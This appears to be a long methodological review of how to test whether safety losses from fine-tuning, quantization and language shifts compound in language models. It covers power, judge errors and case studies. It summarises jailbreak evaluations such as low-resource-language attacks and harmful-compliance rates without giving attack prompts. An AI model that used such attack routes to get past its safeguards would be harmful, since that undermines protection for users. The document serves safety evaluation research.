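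A claim that all the interactions are negligible needs no correction for multiple testing, because every equivalence test has to succeed. But with 20 independent tests, each with 80% power, the chance that they all succeed is only about 1%.

### Estimating power by simulation

The formulas above don't cover an experiment with shared prompts, several seeds and a mixed model all at once. For these, researchers can simulate the whole study. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, from a psychology research unit in Cambridge, describes the basic method, which is to generate random data many times, analyse each set and count the significant results. For a safety experiment the steps are:

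1. Choose the baseline, the two single effects and the smallest interaction worth detecting.
2. Choose how much prompts and seeds vary, using a pilot study if possible.
3. Draw a set of imaginary prompts and seeds, calculate the probability of compliance for each prompt in each cell, and generate the replies at random.
4. Run the planned analysis on these replies and record whether it detects the interaction.
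5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times. The share of successes is the power.
6. Repeat everything with an interaction of zero. About 5% of the results should be significant, and a much higher share means that the analysis underestimates the noise.
7. Change the number of prompts and seeds until the power is acceptable.

In step 6, the interaction has to be zero on the scale that the analysis uses.

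*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) used this approach to plan a test for an interaction, simulating 1,000 datasets at each sample size. Because pilot studies often exaggerate effects, it repeated the simulations with the interaction at 75%, 50% and 25% of the pilot estimate. At 25%, none of the sample sizes tested gave acceptable power.

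Real replies can show whether the simulated noise is realistic. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compared pairs of runs of the same AI agents, so that every difference was noise. When all the test cases in a run shared one random seed, the attack success rate varied 1.7 times as much as it would if the cases were independent. Giving each case its own seed reduced the ratio to 0.9. The study then added artificial effects to one agent's runs to measure power. A test that used all twelve runs detected a 3-point effect in every trial, while a test that compared just two runs detected it in 29.5% of trials.

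## Could the scoring method create an interaction that is not there?

More prompts and seeds reduce random error, but not the judge's consistent mistakes. If the judge makes more of these mistakes on the combined model's replies than on the others, the experiment can show an interaction even when the losses are exactly additive, and a larger sample only makes that false result look more certain.

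### How judge errors enter the contrast

A judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of truly harmful replies that it labels harmful. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmful by mistake. If the true harmful compliance rate is *p*, then:

observed rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If *s* and *f* are the same in all four cells, the false positives cancel out of the interaction contrast, which leaves:

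observed contrast = (*s* − *f*) × true contrast

For any judge better than chance, *s* − *f* is positive, so the contrast shrinks but keeps its sign. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, a true contrast of 10 points becomes 8.8. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) derives the same rule for comparing a model with its quantized copy.

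The shrinkage can be severe. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same 900 replies, and the measured compliance rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% depending on the judge. One small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, recognised only 8 of the 152 replies that the reference judge had labelled compliant. If its true sensitivity is about 5%, it would reduce a 10-point interaction to half a point at most. Overall agreement does not reveal this failure. On another 900 replies, the same judge labelled none as compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78% of them because most were refusals.

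If the judge's error rates differ between cells, they can create an interaction. In the next table, the true losses are exactly additive and the judge's sensitivity is 90% in every cell.

| Model | True rate | Observed, *f* = 2% in every cell | Observed, *f* = 10% in the combined cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 5% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| A only | 15% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| B only | 10% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
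| Both | 20% | 19.6% | 26.0% |
| **Contrast** | **0** | **0** | **+6.4 points** |

The judge mislabels an extra 8% of the combined model's harmless replies. Harmless replies make up 80% of that model's output, so the extra errors create a false interaction of 6.4 percentage points.

An error that depends on only one of the changes usually biases the interaction estimate less. Suppose A is fine-tuning and B is a language shift. With or without fine-tuning, the judge's sensitivity is 90% in both languages, and its false-positive rate is 2% in English and 10% in the other language. If fine-tuning causes a true increase of 10 points in both languages, the measured increase is 8.8 points in English and 8.0 in the other language, so the false contrast is only −0.8. But if the judge's sensitivity in the other language fell to 60% and its false-positive rate there rose to 20%, the measured increase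 there would be 4.0 points, and the losses would look sub-additive by 4.8.

If a judge has the same error rates in every cell, it avoids creating a false interaction only when the interaction is measured in percentage points. For example, true rates of 2%, 6%, 6% and 18% multiply exactly, so their ratio of ratios is 1. With a judge that has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the measured rates are 3.8%, 7.3%, 7.3% and 17.8%, and the ratio of ratios becomes 1.27. The same problem occurs with log-odds.

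### Error rates do differ between conditions

*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two safety classifiers with human labels on 50 harmful prompts per language. One classifier agreed with the human labels on 100% of the Korean replies but only 70% of the Swahili ones, and the other agreed on 88% and 64%. The human labellers read Korean translations of the replies, so some of the Swahili disagreements may come from translation errors.

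A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the reply and how the request was worded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,642 human labels. On plain requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy was 45% for replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for replies from a larger Gemma model. These replies are unusually hard cases because a first judge had already flagged them all as harmful. Accuracy on an ordinary mix would probably be higher. Using several judges didn't reliably solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

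Quantization can affect scoring too. Kaya's judge and human labels differed widely on the size of the same 4-bit shift. In Abbas and colleagues' study of eight small models, a keyword detector missed many refusals from one model family because its phrase list didn't include the curly apostrophe they contained. If compression made a model use phrases with that apostrophe more often, the detector would register a loss of safety. Even a corrected detector overstated the drop in refusal from 4-bit quantization, putting it at 4.7 points when the estimate calibrated with human labels was 3.6. Harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points because some of the lost refusals had become replies that neither refused nor helped.

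### The same requests scored 144, 94 or 4 out of 150

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested 50 AdvBench requests on each of three small models, for a total of 150 cases, and scored the results in three ways.

| Scorer | What it counts as success | Plain English requests | Low-resource languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | No listed refusal phrase | 19 | 144 | +83 points |
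| Fine-tuned classifier | Risk score above 0.5 | 2 | 94 | +61 points |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | A specific and convincing answer | 12 | 4 | −5 points |

We calculated the last column from their published rates. Depending on the scorer, the language shift either severely weakens refusal or slightly reduces harmful compliance. An error that large could easily obscure a 10-point interaction.

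The main reason seems to be that many replies didn't answer the request. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final replies from one model, and 31 of them just translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success. It also repeats the alarming words of the request, which may be why the classifier often gave a high risk score. Under Qwen3's written criteria, a reply with no relevant content counts as a refusal. This keeps harmless text out of the harmful total, but it also records a refusal where the model may only have misunderstood its task.

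The 150 cases had no independent human labels, so the three scorers' error rates are unknown. The scorers also can't be ranked from lenient to strict. For another style of prompt, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases and Qwen3 found 56. A fixed adjustment for a "strict" scorer would therefore not work.

The comparison with English is also uneven, because each low-resource case had several replies and counted as a success if any one succeeded, while each English request had only one reply. Extra replies raise the chance of a false positive: if a judge mislabels 2% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 7.8% chance of mislabeling at least one of four. A researcher who takes the worst of four replies from the combined model but only one from each of the others could create most of the false interaction in the first table. Every cell needs the same number of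 replies and the same rule for choosing between them.

### Lost safety and lost ability

Some scoring methods confuse a loss of safety with a loss of ability, and they err in opposite directions. A model that has lost safety understands a harmful request and helps with it, while a model that has lost ability may be unable to either refuse or help.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on tasks that included multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of the resulting models also answered safety questions with a single character. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, and the harmfulness rate it measured for one Qwen model rose as the text became less coherent. The judge in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) had instructions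 to treat incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical answers as safe, so a broken reply that would raise the harmful rate in the first study would lower it in this one.

Combining changes makes this worse if incoherence itself compounds. In these invented results, A is fine-tuning and B is a language shift:

| Model | Harmful | Refusal | Incoherent | Harmful share of coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
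| Neither change | 5% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| A only | 15% | 83% | 2% | 15% |
| B only | 20% | 70% | 10% | 22% |
| Both | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| **Contrast (points)** | **0** | **−28** | **+28** | **+17** |

The combined model refuses only 30% of requests and gives incoherent, unusable replies to another 40%. Counting the incoherent replies as safe would make the losses look exactly additive, while counting them as harmful would produce an interaction of +28 points. Neither score would show the refusals and the incoherent replies separately.

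The 30% harmful rate is the relevant figure for deciding whether to deploy this exact model, because incoherent replies are of no use to anyone. But it could be misleading about whether the safety losses compound. A later version with better command of the language might give harmful replies where this one gives incoherent ones. If all the incoherent replies became harmful, the rate would be 70%. The last column doesn't resolve this either, because the requests that get coherent replies may be easier, or the model may be more inclined to answer them.

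Incoherence on this scale does occur. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports results for Llama-3-8B on about 315 harmful prompts per language. GPT-4o labelled none of the English replies invalid, but 94 of the Swahili ones. A second judge labelled 71 of the Swahili replies invalid. The two judges almost agreed on how many Swahili replies were unsafe (129 and 133), so they disagreed mostly about which of the others were safe and which were invalid.

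Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, labelled replies from commercial models by hand as harmful, harmless or unrelated. With single requests, language had a significant effect on the mix of labels (p < 0.001) but not on the rate of harmful replies alone (p = 0.089). In longer conversations, isiXhosa and isiZulu had lower rates of harmful replies than English but also more gibberish, so the lower rates aren't good evidence of stronger safeguards.

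A model can have a low harmful rate in a low-resource language even when it understands the prompts. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that English was the least safe language in 22 of 61 model configurations. Only the Grok models showed signs of incomprehension, and separating their genuine replies from confused ones still left English 6 to 9 points less safe than every low-resource language.

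### Which labels to collect

The simplest remedy is to report refusal, harmful content and incoherence separately in every cell, and to calculate a contrast for each. Bin Safi recommends publishing the count for every label, which takes no extra work and would have exposed the judge that never used "comply". Some studies collect this information but don't report it. For example, *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) used a judge with an "invalid" category but reported only the unsafe rates.

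People who speak each language should also label a sample of replies from every cell, because a sample from only the original model, or only in English, can't show whether the judge fails on the combination. This is feasible, since native speakers in that study labelled 100 replies in each of nine languages, and their agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Nikkumbh and colleagues also had native readers check their guard.

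The labellers shouldn't know which model wrote a reply. They will know its language, but a researcher can shuffle replies from the original, fine-tuned and quantized models together within each language. If the Swahili labellers are stricter than the English ones, they will then be equally strict with all the models, so the difference mostly cancels out of the contrast, as in the calculation above.

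Measuring refusal without a judge doesn't avoid the problem. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) considered judges too unreliable for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, so they calculated how likely each model was to produce standard refusal phrases. But native speakers found repeated text, copied prompts, unexpected language switches and corrupted script in the replies. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that this general breakdown could also make refusal phrases less likely.

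Refusal rates on harmless prompts, which every cell already needs as a control, have to be compared model by model. When Abbas and colleagues quantized their eight models to 4 bits, the average refusal rate on safe prompts barely changed (18.6% to 19.1%), but the rate rose by 22.4 points in one Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in another. Harmless prompts also help detect errors by the judge, since nearly every "harmful" label on the replies must be a false positive. If such labels are much more common in the combined cell, the main contrast is suspect. The false-positive rate may not be exactly the same for harmless replies to harmful requests, so this check can't replace human labels.

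### Correcting the rates, and what it costs

With human labels, a researcher can estimate *s* and *f* and solve the first equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. In the first example, applying it with the combined cell's own error rates brings that cell's observed 26% back to 20%, and the false interaction disappears. Applying it with the other cells' error rates gives 27.3%, which raises the false interaction from +6.4 points to +7.3.

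*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem in real data on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than another, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model with its own error rates put it 0.2 points behind, but the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. The interval was this wide because the judge was barely better than chance on one model's answers, so the correction divided by an *s* − *f* close to zero.

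Even with a good judge, the correction adds a lot of uncertainty. Suppose each cell in the first example has 440 independent prompts, plus separate human labels for 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies. The standard error of the contrast rises from 3.3 points without correction to 5.6 with it. At low compliance rates, most of the added error comes from estimating *f*, so more of the labels should go to harmless replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing the labels and a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from labelling a limited sample.

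Abbas and colleagues used a method that needs fewer human labels. They sorted all replies into four groups according to the labels of two automatic scorers, had people label a sample from each group, and weighted the human results by group size. Their interval for the rise in harmful compliance is narrow (1.7 to 3.5 points) only because they assumed that the human results within a group were the same at every precision. A difference of 2.6 points between precisions within the groups would erase the effect, and they had too few labels to rule out differences of more than 20 points. An interaction test that pooled human labels across cells would likewise assume that the scorers' errors do not vary between cells, which is what it needs to check.

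When labels are scarce, a researcher can calculate how often the judge would have to err to create the apparent interaction by itself. Suppose the observed rates of harmful replies are 5% for the original model, 15% and 20% with each degradation alone, and 45% with both, a contrast of +15 points. If the losses add and the judge makes no other errors, the true combined rate is 30%, and the judge must have mislabelled 21% of the combined model's harmless replies. Finding only two or three mistakes in a random sample of 100 such replies would rule out an error rate that high.

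## How have AI robustness studies treated combined perturbations?

Researchers have tested image classifiers, robots and chatbots under combined perturbations for years, but few of their studies can show whether the effects interact. Most were designed to find which model performs best under difficult conditions, which requires only a score for each condition. Showing an interaction also requires a prediction for the combined condition. Many studies give no prediction, or give one that would be wrong even if the losses simply added.

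### One corruption at a time

ImageNet-C, the best-known benchmark of damaged images, deliberately applies only one kind of corruption at a time. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and pixelation, to the photos in a standard test set, each at five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every photo. For each kind, they add up a model's error rates over the five levels and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older model. The model's overall score is the average of these 15 ratios, written as a percentage.

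Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that people cope well with new combinations of corruptions, but their benchmark applies only one corruption to each photo, so it never combines fog with camera shake, for example. Covering every pair at every combination of severities would take 2,625 versions of each photo, even if the order of the two corruptions didn't matter. The average over single corruptions doesn't measure how a model would do on those pairs.

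The benchmark does show that a conclusion can depend on the scale. ResNet-50, a newer model, scored 76.7 against AlexNet's 100 (lower is better), but it also made fewer errors on undamaged photos (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich first subtracted each model's errors on undamaged photos, most of the newer models' apparent advantage disappeared.

### Mixed attacks on images

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied attackers who alter an image to make a classifier fail. In a union attack, the attacker tries two methods separately on each image and keeps whichever works. The attacker can also mix the methods on one image, for example by using 30% of the allowed pixel noise and 70% of the allowed rotation.

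An analysis of simple linear classifiers predicted that mixing two kinds of pixel noise would be no stronger than the union attack, but that mixing noise with small rotations and shifts would be stronger. Neural networks were then tested on 1,000 images per dataset.

| Images | Attacks | Accuracy under the union | Accuracy under mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Noise and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
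| Small photos | Noise and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Small photos | Two kinds of noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The results broadly fit the predictions, although Tramèr and Boneh treat the 3.1-point drop in the last row as no real gain in strength without giving an interval for it. Their study is better than much of the later work in that it states a prediction. But their mixtures split a single budget, so no image gets both attacks at full strength. This is like the test for Loewe additivity, which also trades part of one dose for part of another, and unlike the case of a model that is both fully fine-tuned and fully quantized.

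Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, applied both attacks at full strength. They compared the result only with the union attack and concluded that the combination is stronger. They also published all four cells of the two-by-two table, which is enough to calculate the interaction. The table below shows the accuracy on small photos of four classifiers that differ in which attacks they faced during training. A positive contrast means the two attacks together did more damage than expected from their separate losses.

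| Attacks used in training | No attack | Noise | Rotation | Union | Both | Contrast in points | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 84.9% | 56.6% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 4.5% | −14.3 | +0.11 |
| Noise or rotation, whichever was worse | 84.7% | 54.8% | 77.4% | 53.7% | 20.4% | +27.0 | +1.07 |
| Both together | 82.8% | 44.5% | 68.0% | 42.8% | 23.7% | +6.0 | +0.13 |
| Noise, rotation and both, at random | 83.7% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 53.5% | 40.2% | +6.1 | +0.08 |

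Measured in percentage points, the interaction ranges from clearly sub-additive to strongly super-additive. Measured in log-odds, three of the four classifiers are close to additive. The contrast in the first row had to be negative, because adding the two losses would give an accuracy of −9.8%.

The second classifier is the exception on both scales. It was trained against each attack but never against both at once. Its scores outside the "Both" column differ from the last classifier's by less than 1.5 points, but its accuracy under both attacks is only half as high. The pattern was similar at a weaker training setting, but on handwritten digits the gap between these two classifiers was much smaller (+0.30 against +0.21 in log-odds). The published tables contain no intervals.

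The union is also useful in safety tests. A researcher can count the harmful requests that a model fulfils under either change alone, then check whether the model with both changes fulfils more. Any excess is the minimum number of requests that the model fulfils only when both changes are present. In the first row above, at least 6.7% of the photos failed only under both attacks, even though the contrast is negative. Every cell must use the same requests, but the researcher doesn't need to assume anything about how the two sets of failures overlap. If replies vary at random, the comparison tends to undercount these requests, because each request has two chances to be included in the union.

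### Worse than either change alone

Other image studies measured accuracy on many combinations but did not test whether the losses add. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) built 160 test sets from six corruptions, including all 30 ordered pairs and some images with all six. The goal was to maximize accuracy on combinations after training only on single corruptions and clean images. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2021) combined rotation with noise and reported the mean and spread of accuracy across 69 image sets. That spread could be large even if the two effects were additive.

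More recent studies often compare the combination with the worse of the single conditions. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that call software tools, used five selected pairs of perturbations at two severities. Many combined scores were below both single scores, which the paper described as negative interactions. But additive and even sub-additive losses can produce the same pattern. In the first invented example, compliance was 15% and 20% with each change alone. A rate of 22% with both was worse than either but 8 points below the additive prediction.

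The samples were also small, with 16 tasks for each combination of model, pair and severity, so one task changes the score by more than 6 points. With four independent cells of that size and success rates near 50%, the contrast would have a standard error of 25 points. *ToolRobustBench* does warn that floor effects can make a combined condition look easier than a single one. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, similarly compares the combined score with the lowest single score, but adds that this comparison alone does not establish an interaction.

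*What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) estimated how much correcting the lighting, the camera angle or both would reduce a robot's risk of failure. For the model OpenVLA, correcting the lighting alone reduced the risk by 4 points, correcting the angle alone reduced it by 19, and correcting both reduced it by 86. This implies that poor lighting alone had raised the risk by 67 points and a poor angle alone by 82. Either was usually enough to cause failure, so the contrast (86 − 67 − 82) is −63 points. Another model, π0.5, was mostly affected by blur, and its losses were close to additive.

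### Why ablation ladders can't show interactions

Researchers often explain a combined result with an ablation ladder. They start from a baseline, add one component at a time, and credit each component with the change at its step. The credit depends on the order. In the invented experiment with eight cells, compliance rose from 5% with no changes to 40% with quantization, fine-tuning and a language shift. Different ladders divide those 35 points differently:

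| Order of adding the changes | Quantization | Fine-tuning | Language shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, fine-tuning, language | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning, language, quantization | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Language, quantization, fine-tuning | 4 | 26 | 5 |

Every row is arithmetically correct, but a developer who saw only the first would probably worry about language, and one who saw only the last would worry about fine-tuning. Each ladder includes only one of the three single changes, so it can't provide the four cells needed for any two-way contrast. Averaging over all six possible orders gives 6.5, 17 and 11.5 points, which divides the total more fairly but still hides the interactions.

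Removing one component at a time from the full combination can also misstate the total effect. In the same example, the three removals lower compliance by 12, 26 and 20 points, which add up to 58, although the total increase was only 35. For OpenVLA, the sum is too low. Correcting lighting and camera angle separately yields gains that add up to 23 points, while correcting them together yields 86. Someone who tested only single corrections could conclude that neither mattered much.

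*One Table, Many Queries* (2026) does better in a study of models for spreadsheet-like data. It trained models to generate data, fill in missing values, make predictions, or do several of these. It then calculated the interaction contrast, which is how much the benefit of adding one training goal changed when another was already present. It reported this contrast on a rank-based score, with uncertainty intervals. Training on both generation and filling in missing values helped less than the sum of their separate benefits on all twelve measures of those two abilities. Filling in missing values and prediction seemed to reinforce each other on most measures, but those intervals included zero.

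### Counting significant interactions

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, ran one of the largest factorial studies of language models. They crossed ten factors, including model size, instruction quality and the number of worked examples in the prompt, and tested each of the 1,536 resulting setups on the same 600 questions about whether one statement follows from another. The models were four sizes of LLaMA and their instruction-tuned versions.

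They used analysis of variance to divide the variation in accuracy between setups into main effects and interactions. They then counted the significant two-way and three-way interactions involving each factor. Calibration, a method for correcting a model's bias towards particular answers, was involved in eight, more than any other factor. On average, it lowered accuracy in all but the smallest model. Some of the smallest model's best results came from combining calibration with particular instructions and examples from a different task. Tests of one factor at a time could easily have missed this.

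The count helps find factors that need care, but it doesn't measure the size or direction of their interactions. It also depends on how precisely each interaction is estimated. Weber and colleagues corrected for multiple tests by requiring a p-value below 0.00059, which means an estimate at least about 3.4 standard errors from zero. A 4-point interaction would count if its standard error were 1 point, but not if it were 2. Adding factors to the experiment can also raise the count because it creates more interactions to test.

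With such a strict threshold, finding no significant interactions is also weak evidence that effects add. An interaction whose true size is 3 standard errors would be detected only about a third of the time. Weber and colleagues nonetheless suggest that the main effects of factors with few or no significant interactions can be interpreted directly.

### A projection without combined data

Banterhearts' *The Safety Tax of Inference Optimization* (2026), the project's Technical Report 137, pools three experiments on small models that separately varied the quantization level, the number of simultaneous requests, and the software that ran the model. The report projects safety scores for 24 deployments by adding the losses from quantization and simultaneous requests. It states that it has no factorial data and labels additivity "Assumed, not validated".

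The assumption is probably harmless for those two changes. Handling several requests at once doesn't alter the weights, and it changed the safety score by at most 0.4 points. But the experiment tested this only on 4-bit copies. Running a 2-bit copy with eight requests at once would have completed a two-by-two table for either model. Banterhearts instead proposes a future experiment with 448 configurations and about 428,000 replies.

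Adding the software's effect is much riskier. Llama 3.2 1B scored 81.7% as a 4-bit copy in one program and 56.6% at 16 bits in another, so the comparison changed both the software and the precision. The report suggests that adding this loss to the 35.2 points lost at 2 bits could bring the score below 30%. That deployment can't exist, because its weights would have to be stored at both 2 and 16 bits.

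The report also averages two models that moved in opposite directions. At 2 bits, Llama 3.2 1B lost 35.2 points, while Llama 3.2 3B gained 6.0. Banterhearts ignores the signs, gets an average effect of 20.6 points, and attributes 57% of the total "safety cost" to quantization. With the signs included, the average loss is 14.6 points, but neither average describes either model. The interval, from −6.0 to 35.2, is just the two models' results, because resampling two values can't produce anything more extreme. The report's advice that developers test each model separately is sounder than its ranking.

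Its "combined worst case" is the 1B model at 2 bits with one request at a time, so quantization is the only change contributing to it. Even when a worst case combines several changes, reporting only that case exaggerates the interaction. If eight combinations had the same true contrast, and their estimates had independent errors with a standard error of 4 points, the largest estimate would be about 5.7 points too high on average. Publishing every combination, as Jadhav and colleagues did in their study of programming prompts, lets readers see whether the worst one is typical.

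### Studies that estimate the interaction

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, planned their study around an additive prediction. They rewrote prompts to imitate English learners' grammar and word choice, added typing errors, or made both changes. Four models answered questions from six benchmarks in the original and all three altered versions. On questions with fixed answers, the performance loss from both changes together was usually close to the sum of the separate losses or smaller. On open-ended tasks, the pattern varied between models and scoring methods.

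Some of the sub-additive results may come from a floor, since a model that guesses on a four-option test still gets about 25% right. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the interaction as descriptive, not as evidence of a mechanism. They also had people check 288 of the prompts that had both changes, because a prompt that has lost essential information is no longer the same question. Safety studies that translate requests need a similar check, since a request may no longer be harmful after a bad translation.

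*SameFact* goes further by giving an interval for each model's interaction. It contains 300 pairs of situations in which an AI agent could take a particular action, such as publishing software. The situations in each pair differ in one fact that determines whether the action is safe, such as whether the rules permit publication. A model's sensitivity is how much more often it takes the action when the action is safe than when it is unsafe.

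The experiment crossed two features of the test. The prompt either presented the decision as a checkpoint or let the agent continue its work naturally. The agent's options were either limited to taking the proposed action or stopping, or included other actions as well. The table shows the sensitivity, in points, for each combination.

| Model | Checkpoint, two choices | Checkpoint, open choice | Natural, two choices | Natural, open choice | Interaction (95% interval) |
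|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 68.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 | +12.1 (7.4 to 16.8) |
| Mistral | 44.8 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 38.2 | +28.0 (22.8 to 33.4) |
| Gemma | 28.1 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 18.0 | +18.9 (14.3 to 23.6) |
| GLM | 36.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | +13.4 (9.1 to 17.9) |
| DeepSeek | 41.1 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 | −24.1 (−27.9 to −20.4) |
| MiniMax | 48.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 40.6 | +16.1 (10.4 to 21.6) |

Readers could not tell from the average interaction, +10.7 points, that DeepSeek's is strongly negative. *SameFact* reports each model separately and tests whether the interactions differ between models. The differences are extremely unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁷⁰).

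The study calculated its intervals by resampling whole pairs. Because many pairs came from the same templates, the study also resampled 43 template families and repeated the analysis leaving out one family at a time. The differences between models remained highly significant.

In the published cells, GLM took nearly every action under natural prompts, whether it was safe or not, so its sensitivity was close to zero and had almost no room to fall. Some of its interaction may therefore reflect that floor. Sensitivity is also a difference between two rates, which makes the interaction a three-way one between the safety fact, the framing and the available choices. The two factors are features of the test rather than damage to the model, so the results are useful as a guide to method but don't show that safety losses compound.

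## Do fine-tuning and a change of language reinforce each other?

Fine-tuning and a change of language reinforced each other in one small model, at least for Korean. Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmless data and tested it in several languages. Answers that their judge flagged as harmful became much more common in Korean but barely changed in English. The judge's figures probably overstate the rise in Korean. Other combinations of model and language have given quite different results.

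### The Tiny Aya experiment

The training data was 600 harmless instructions with answers, each in English, Korean and Chinese, or 1,800 examples in total. The team trained a LoRA adapter on this data three times, with different random seeds. They then tested the original and fine-tuned models on 291 harmful requests from MultiJail, a multilingual benchmark, in those three languages and in Swahili. They counted an answer as flagged if Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, labelled it unsafe or controversial.

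The team preregistered three predictions: flagged answers would rise more in Korean than in English, a repair method called SafeGrad would limit the rise in Korean, and refusals would fall in Swahili even though the training data contained no Swahili. They already knew the results for one seed, so only the other two seeds were a fair test, and all three predictions held for both.

| Flagged answers | English | Korean |
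|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Fine-tuned (average of three seeds) | 7.8% | 17.9% |
| Change in points | +0.9 | +12.7 |

The interaction contrast is 11.8 points (95% interval 6.8 to 16.7). That interval accounts for variation between prompts but not between training runs. The three seeds gave contrasts of 14.1, 9.6 and 11.7 points, and a t interval for their mean runs from 6.2 to 17.4. Both intervals exclude zero, so neither source of variation alone is likely to explain the result.

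### Does the result depend on the scale?

Fine-tuning multiplied the flagged rate by 3.5 in Korean and by 1.1 in English, so the ratio of ratios is 3.1. The log-odds contrast is +1.25. If we treat each rate as coming from 291 independent answers, rough 95% intervals are 1.4 to 6.8 for the ratio of ratios and 0.4 to 2.1 for the log-odds contrast. The losses therefore compound on all three scales.

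They also exceed every prediction discussed earlier, from the larger single effect to multiplied risks. Those predictions for the combined rate all fall between 5.8% and 7.8% because neither change did much by itself, so the choice among them hardly matters.

Korean also went from a lower flagged rate than English before fine-tuning to a higher one afterwards, and no order-preserving change of scale can remove an interaction like that. But this reversal is not established, because the original difference was only 15 flagged answers against 20. Even if all 15 requests flagged in Korean were also flagged in English, the strongest possible evidence of a difference, an exact McNemar test would give p = 0.06. Still, a change of scale could remove the interaction only if the model was really less safe in Korean from the start and fine-tuning really made it somewhat less safe in English. Even then,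 the scale would probably have to stretch a very small difference between the original rates to match a 10-point difference between the final ones.

The choice of scale matters more on a second benchmark, the 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest. Fine-tuning raised the flagged rate from 1.0% to 2.8% in English and from 6.0% to 16.5% in Korean. The increase was 8.7 points larger in Korean (3.5 to 13.8), but both rates rose by a factor of about 2.8, and the log-odds contrast is below 0.1. The English baseline is only two flagged answers, so the ratio is very uncertain. Even so, the evidence for compounding on every scale comes only from MultiJail.

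### How much of the rise do people confirm?

Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from one seed without knowing which model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, and all three intervals exclude zero. The guard's labels gave a rise of 14.1 points on the same basis, so the readers confirmed about 40% to 75% of it. One of the paper's authors had also read two smaller samples. Unsafe answers rose from 1 to 5 out of 94 in one and from 5 to 11 out of 145 in the other, but neither rise was significant.

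A guard with the same error rates in every cell would make the contrast smaller, not larger. This guard must therefore make different errors in different cells, or use a broader definition of harm than the readers did. A broader definition may explain some of the gap, because the contrast falls to 8.8 points (4.7 to 13.1) when only answers labelled "unsafe" are counted and "controversial" ones are not.

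Harmless prompts provide another check. After fine-tuning, the share of answers to these prompts that the guard flagged rose by 5.5 points in Korean and 3.7 points in English. If the guard wrongly flagged the same additional shares of answers to harmful prompts, most of the error would cancel out of the contrast, leaving about 10 points (roughly 4 to 17). This correction is loose because the harmless prompts were designed to look dangerous and nobody read the answers.

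The English answers still need a proper human reading. Two of the outside readers marked answers to 40 English prompts, and the number they considered unsafe fell after fine-tuning, from 10 to 7 for one reader and from 7 to 5 for the other. So they weren't simply marking every fine-tuned answer more harshly, but 40 prompts are far too few to measure an interaction. If the unsafe rate in English didn't change, the readers' figures imply a contrast of about 6 to 10 points for that seed, compared with 14 from the guard.

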